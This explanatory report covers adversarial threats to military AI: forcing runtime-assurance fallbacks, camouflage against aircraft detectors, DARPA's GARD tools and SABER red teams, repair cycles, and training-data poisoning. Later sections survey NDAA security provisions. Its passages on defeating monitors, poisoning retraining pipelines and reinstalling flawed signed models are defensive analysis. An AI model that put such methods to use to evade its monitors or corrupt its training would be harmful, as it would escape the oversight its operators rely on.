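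### Triggering the fallback on purpose

A sensible precaution in Auto GCAS could help an attacker. The system will not start a recovery if one of the subsystems it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might make it steer the aircraft toward the ground. An opponent who could make a healthy subsystem look faulty would therefore remove the protection. Hobbs and colleagues describe the precaution as a defence against equipment failure, and none of these accounts describes such an attack.

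An opponent who can trigger the fallback at will can limit the defender to the fallback's performance. Suppose 10 percent of attackers get through when the aid works properly, 25 percent when the crew use the fallback, and 70 percent when the aid is deceived and nobody notices. Forcing the fallback every time raises the share who get through from 10 to 25 percent, which harms the defender, but far less than an undetected deception would.

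The value of the fallback depends on how often the monitor detects the deception. If it detects half of the attempts, the opponent succeeds in

0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 47.5 percent

of attacks. If the monitor trusts the same deceived sensor and detects none, the figure is 70 percent, and the fallback has achieved nothing. The objection that a monitor fails along with its model is therefore more serious than the objection that opponents can trigger it.

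Both become worse when the fallback is poor. Runtime assurance assumes that a safe action is always available. A car can stop, and an aircraft can circle. The backup in Bansal and colleagues' earlier design could only bring the car to a full stop, which made the design overcautious even when the learned software was working. An air defence crew may have no safe action, because holding fire can let a missile through and firing can kill the passengers of an airliner.

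Designers can at least leave the defender some options when the learned model fails. Fighters can still take off to look, ships can still turn away, and crews can still track every aircraft by radar. These actions give the defender time without committing it to a shot. They also use fuel and tire crews, which an opponent may exploit by triggering the fallback repeatedly. A monitor should record what triggered each fallback and, as with refusals, alert the crew if the number suddenly rises.

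## Testing under attack and repairing models in service

A fallback limits the harm from a deception, but the weakness stays in the model and the opponent can exploit it again. Engineers can look for weaknesses before an aid enters service and repair the model after an opponent finds one.

### What an average leaves out

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, meaning examples they set aside before training, and report an average:

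error rate = sum over conditions of (share of test images × error rate in that condition)

Suppose a test of an aircraft detector uses 1,000 overhead images. In 900 the aircraft are bare, and the detector misses 2 percent. In 90 they are under netting, and it misses 10 percent. In the last 10 they have objects on their wings, and it misses 80 percent. The average miss rate is 3.5 percent, but an opponent who puts objects on every aircraft's wings raises it to 80 percent. The average weights each condition by how often the developers photographed it, but in use the opponent decides how often each one occurs.

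Reporting results separately for each condition would expose the problem, but ten images are too few to measure it. If the model misses eight of ten, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. Testers would learn more from 200 new images showing cheap countermeasures an opponent could use than from another 10,000 of bare aircraft.

### Describing the attacker

Nobody can check a claim that a model is robust until the testers describe the attacker. The description below is one possibility, for an aid that helps defend an airfield.

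| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The attacker has the public model that the vendor started from, but not the finished aid |
| Access | It can fly within radar range and transmit by radio, but it can't enter the defender's network |
| Budget | Six decoys, 20 practice flights and one month |
| Aim | Get at least one of three attacking aircraft to the runway |
| Measure of harm | Attackers that get through, friendly aircraft fired on and interceptors used |

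Researchers call a test white-box if the attackers have the model, grey-box if they know part of its design, and black-box if they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A white-box test comes closest to the worst case, but it can lead an air force to spend money defending against attacks that nobody could mount. In a black-box test, a model may pass only because the testers ran out of time. Running both tests shows how much secrecy protects the model. If an aircraft detector misses 60 percent of aircraft in both, guarding the model more closely won't help much. In both tests, the testers should be free to change their attack after studying the defence, since many defences have withstood standard attacks but failed against tailored ones.

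Testers should measure harm by the effect on the mission, because a classifier's score can overstate or understate it. A detector that misses an aircraft in 40 percent of video frames may do no harm if the misses are scattered and the tracking software keeps following the aircraft. But the base may lose its runway after a drop of only one percentage point in accuracy if all the additional errors involve one type of missile. The National Academies add that a targeting aid may need few false alarms while a surveillance aid may need few misses, so testers should use the setting the mission requires.

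### The 2023 review of Air Force testing

In a 2023 study for the Air Force, the National Academies reported that most existing research on attacks against AI assumed the attacker had unimpeded access to the model, which the ordinary protections on Air Force systems would probably prevent. Researchers measured attacks and defences on benchmark datasets that could not simulate operations, and defences built for known attacks did not work against novel ones. The study also found that researchers poorly understood how attacks affect people working with AI.

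The first finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same chapter warns that an attack developed on an accessible model may also work against a protected one, and that an opponent can use camouflage without any access.

Testers can't try every possible backdoor trigger, so the committee also suggested making a model fail on purpose with a simulated backdoor and checking whether the runtime monitor detects the failure. This tests the monitor against failures that visibly reduce performance, but a backdoor that changes the label of one aircraft might not have a visible effect on performance.

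Some of this has changed since 2023. Bunzel's comparison measured how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust, but only on benchmark photographs. The experiments with West Point cadets measured how people respond to wrong advice, but no opponent chose the errors. The main development in operational testing is a DARPA programme that grew out of dissatisfaction with laboratory attacks.

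### GARD's tools

DARPA's first large effort, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), focused on defences. When DARPA announced it in 2019, existing defences protected against specific attacks their designers had defined in advance. DARPA's *GARD* describes how attacks came to need less knowledge of the model while growing stronger against countermeasures.

GARD's most visible products were testing tools. DARPA released Armory, software that tests a defence against known attacks in scenarios that researchers can alter and repeat. Armory draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library that began outside the programme and covers evasion, poisoning and extraction of a model or its data. GARD researchers also used a public collection of real examples of physical patch attacks, according to ExecutiveGov (2021), a news site on government contracting. Sharing these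 tools lets a second team repeat a test and catch errors that made a defence look stronger than it was.

The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. Turek, a DARPA official, told DefenseScoop (2024) that it had built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks and added noise, and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He was assessing his own agency's work, and the defences described earlier still often fail under attack. The testing tools are probably the more lasting result.

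### SABER's red teams

The successor programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), instead funds a red team to attack military systems that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers have not demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, so the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

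DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) sets out a 24-month programme. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months on self-driving ground vehicles and nine on small helicopter-type drones. Each exercise includes four week-long experiments, the first of which records what existing tools can do. The team tries to slow the vehicles' progress toward a destination and to lower the share of drone missions that succeed.

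The team gets no passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors in advance. It has to find a way in through the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the software that retrains the model. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, complains in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". The organisers plan to vary what the team knows. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists white-, grey-, black- and "hidden-box" levels. The last presumably means that the attackers can't even query the system. The team also has to deal with several sensors at once, and the organisers will test how easy its attacks are to notice.

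DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

score = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are weights. DARPA wants the score to rise by 10 percent by the third month of each exercise, 20 percent by the sixth and 40 percent by the ninth.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the vehicle's remaining speed (P), 0.2 for the attacker's time and 0.2 for cost. An attack that cuts the vehicle to 40 percent of its normal speed, at half the maximum time and cost, scores 2.3. Cheap paint that cuts it only to 60 percent, at a tenth of the maximum time and cost, scores 2.5. Ranking the paint higher suits a test of realistic opponents, who may well prefer it. But doing nothing would score 1.7, more than the 1.4 for an attack that halves the vehicle's speed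 at maximum time and cost. The score can also rise because attackers became quicker, even if the vehicle is no more vulnerable than before. A commander deciding whether to trust the vehicle should therefore ask for P by itself.

SABER covers only part of what an air force needs to know. Its models interpret sensor data, so it excludes language-model assistants. It also excludes cyber attacks on the command posts of the side being tested. The programme will share feedback with that side but will not build defences. Neither platform is an air defence aid, although the FAQ says the red team's effectiveness will depend partly on degrading a human supervisor's decisions.

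No SABER results appear to be public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the 24 months began with the first contract, the drone exercise will start in spring 2027. Participants need secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see the most useful figures.

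### Repairing a model

Even a good red team will miss weaknesses that an opponent later finds. In 2024 Schuyler Moore of US Central Command used the example of Russia's tyre-covered bombers to argue that models take too long to repair. The War Zone quotes her describing a force that needs six months to retrain its software, only for the opponent to put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted users to be able to label new images and submit them to retrain the model, without employing their own AI developers.

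The cycle begins when someone notices the change, which is hard because a missed aircraft raises no alarm. Analysts can check the detector each week against 20 aircraft whose positions they know from another source. If it normally misses 10 percent, six or more misses in a week should happen by chance about once in 89 weeks, so six can serve as the threshold for suspecting a change. If new camouflage has raised the miss rate to 40 percent, misses should reach that threshold in 87 percent of weeks.

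Analysts then collect and label images of the changed aircraft, and engineers retrain the model. The engineers should keep the old examples in the training data, or an earlier disguise may work again. Retesting also has to cover the old conditions, because a model that has learned to recognize aircraft with cluttered wings may start to mistake debris in scrapyards for aircraft. The force then has to distribute the new version to every unit that uses the model.

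Modular software shortens the retest. If recognition, tracking and threat ranking are separate components with fixed connections, engineers can replace the recogniser and test only the new one and its connections. Testing the connections includes checking that the scores still mean the same thing. If the new recogniser reports 0.95 where the old one reported 0.8, the higher score could push a harmless track over the ranking stage's threshold.

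Signed updates let the force send a new model over a network instead of by courier. The developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file, and the receiving software checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed the file, the check fails. The table uses invented figures, in days, to show how far these measures might shorten a six-month cycle.

| Step | Original cycle | Modular software and signed updates | Users also label images |
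|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Collect and label images | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| Retrain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Retest | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Distribute | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 180 | 106 | 51 |

A force could save more time by testing the new model on fewer cases, but it would know less about how often the model makes errors. A model that makes no errors in 1,000 test cases could still have an error rate of up to 0.3 percent. With only 100 error-free cases, the rate could be as high as 3 percent.

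How much a shorter cycle helps depends on how quickly the opponent can respond. If the opponent starts on a new disguise as soon as each repair arrives, the model is out of date for this share of the time:

repair time / (repair time + time the opponent needs for the next change)

| Repair time | Opponent needs 1 day | Opponent needs 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 99 percent | 86 percent |
| 51 days | 98 percent | 63 percent |
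| 7 days | 88 percent | 19 percent |

Moore is right that a six-month repair cycle is too slow, but against an opponent who needs only a day, a weekly cycle is too slow as well. Engineers do better to make each repair broader, for example by training on many kinds of objects on the wings instead of only tyres, so that the next disguise is harder to find. Her example also assumes that the next disguise will work. An opponent without a copy of the model can't easily check this, and may cover a whole fleet with a disguise that doesn't work.

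### How an update can carry an attack

A force that retrains a model on images of its opponent gives the opponent some influence over the training data. The National Academies list this among the scenarios that red teams should study, with an adversary using camouflage and concealment to influence what the model learns without ever breaching the network. If every tyre-covered bomber stands beside the same kind of fuel truck, the retrained model may rely on the truck and still pass its tests, as the launcher classifier did with sand. The opponent could then hide the bombers from the model by moving the trucks.

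An intruder with access to the stored data can target a model more precisely. DARPA's solicitation gives the example of altering training data so that a model performs worse in one environment but still does well on test ranges. SABER will test poisoned retraining pipelines, although DARPA does not guarantee that the defenders will train on every poisoned set.

A signature offers no protection here because it proves only that the file came from the developer unchanged, and a developer who does not know the model is poisoned would still sign it.

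Rollback, the ability to restore the previous version, limits the damage from a faulty update once someone has noticed it. Units should store the old model locally so that they can switch back without a network. But the old model still has the weakness that prompted the update. Old versions also carry valid signatures, so an opponent who can deliver files might reinstall one with a known flaw. The software can prevent this by refusing any version older than the current one unless an authorised person approves it.

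The best chance to catch poisoning comes before release. Engineers can run the old and new models on the same 2,000 earlier images and compare the labels. If 30 changed, an analyst can examine them all in about an hour. The final test images should come from a different place and source than the training images, and should be stored on a network that the people collecting training data can't reach.

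According to the National Academies, keeping training data away from operational networks involves an inherent trade-off, because it blocks several attacks but also prevents near-real-time updates from the field. They suggest that the Air Force consider "battle reserve" models, which a force would presumably keep out of peacetime use so that an opponent can't study their responses. Commanders could switch to a reserve model on the first day of a war, before any repair is ready. But the model would have no record in service, and engineers would have to keep updating it as aircraft and sensors change.

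### Are these vulnerabilities new?

The Atlantic Council argued in 2026 that military AI does not create a new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but does change the consequences, because commanders come to depend on the software. Drawing on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, its researchers judged people to be more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computers, because people fall for phishing and lose skills they hand over to machines. Their remedies include training and rehearsed backup ways to pass information.

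Others want separate protection for models. Finch, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*, calls for continuous checks on the data that enter military models, especially data from less secure networks. He works for the security company Everfox and recommends a type of product for these checks, so he has a commercial interest in the advice. But DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) supports part of his case. In it, Bastian says the military has long had established procedures for testing cybersecurity but has no well-developed way to assess AI-enabled systems already in use.

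The National Academies wrote in 2023 that traditional threats, such as stolen access and flawed software, often outweigh attacks aimed at the AI itself. It would therefore be a mistake for an air force to buy elaborate defences for its models but leave its passwords weak.

Engineers can usually fix an ordinary software flaw by correcting the faulty lines and testing the correction, but a model that misses tyre-covered bombers has no faulty line to correct, and retraining may move the weakness elsewhere. An opponent can exploit the weakness without entering a network, and a cybersecurity inspection would not find it. A disguise that fools the model can work against every unit that uses the same version, whereas a second human observer may see through a disguise that fooled the first.

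### What US law requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which predates the latest legislation, requires the Pentagon's test office to evaluate such weapons in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action", as the National Academies quote it. The directive doesn't cover aids that only recommend.

Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence law, which took effect in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to put in place a security policy for all the department's AI. The policy must address model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks, supply-chain attacks and attacks that exploit how software saves and loads models. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring. A report to Congress on current practices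 and gaps was due by 31 August 2026. Both dates have passed, but the section doesn't require the department to publish either document.

Physical deception is not on that list. The list is open-ended, and the testing standards must cover "unauthorized manipulation", so the department's policy could include painted trucks and false radar echoes. But a policy that dealt only with files and networks would still address every threat Congress named.

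The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that covers data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The Defense Department must write the framework's requirements into its purchasing rules. The framework's most stringent level should resemble the protection of national security systems. But the Secretary must weigh the benefits against any slowdown in AI development, and the section sets no deadline for finishing the framework.

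*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the U.S. Department of Defense to have a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess every major AI system by January 2028. The framework must include testing procedures and security requirements, but the text doesn't mention red teams or tests under attack. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, among other conditions. An air defence aid with a few hundred trained operators could therefore be exempt from the assessment, however much harm its errors might do.

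Other provisions support this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that under Section 1507, the Secretary must certify the decision to Congress before eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by other states. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), the department has a year to add AI to its cybersecurity training.

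According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, AI security is an area where Congress and the Pentagon agree. But it says the Pentagon may carry out the assessment framework with less attention to safety than the text suggests, because its leaders want to adopt AI faster.
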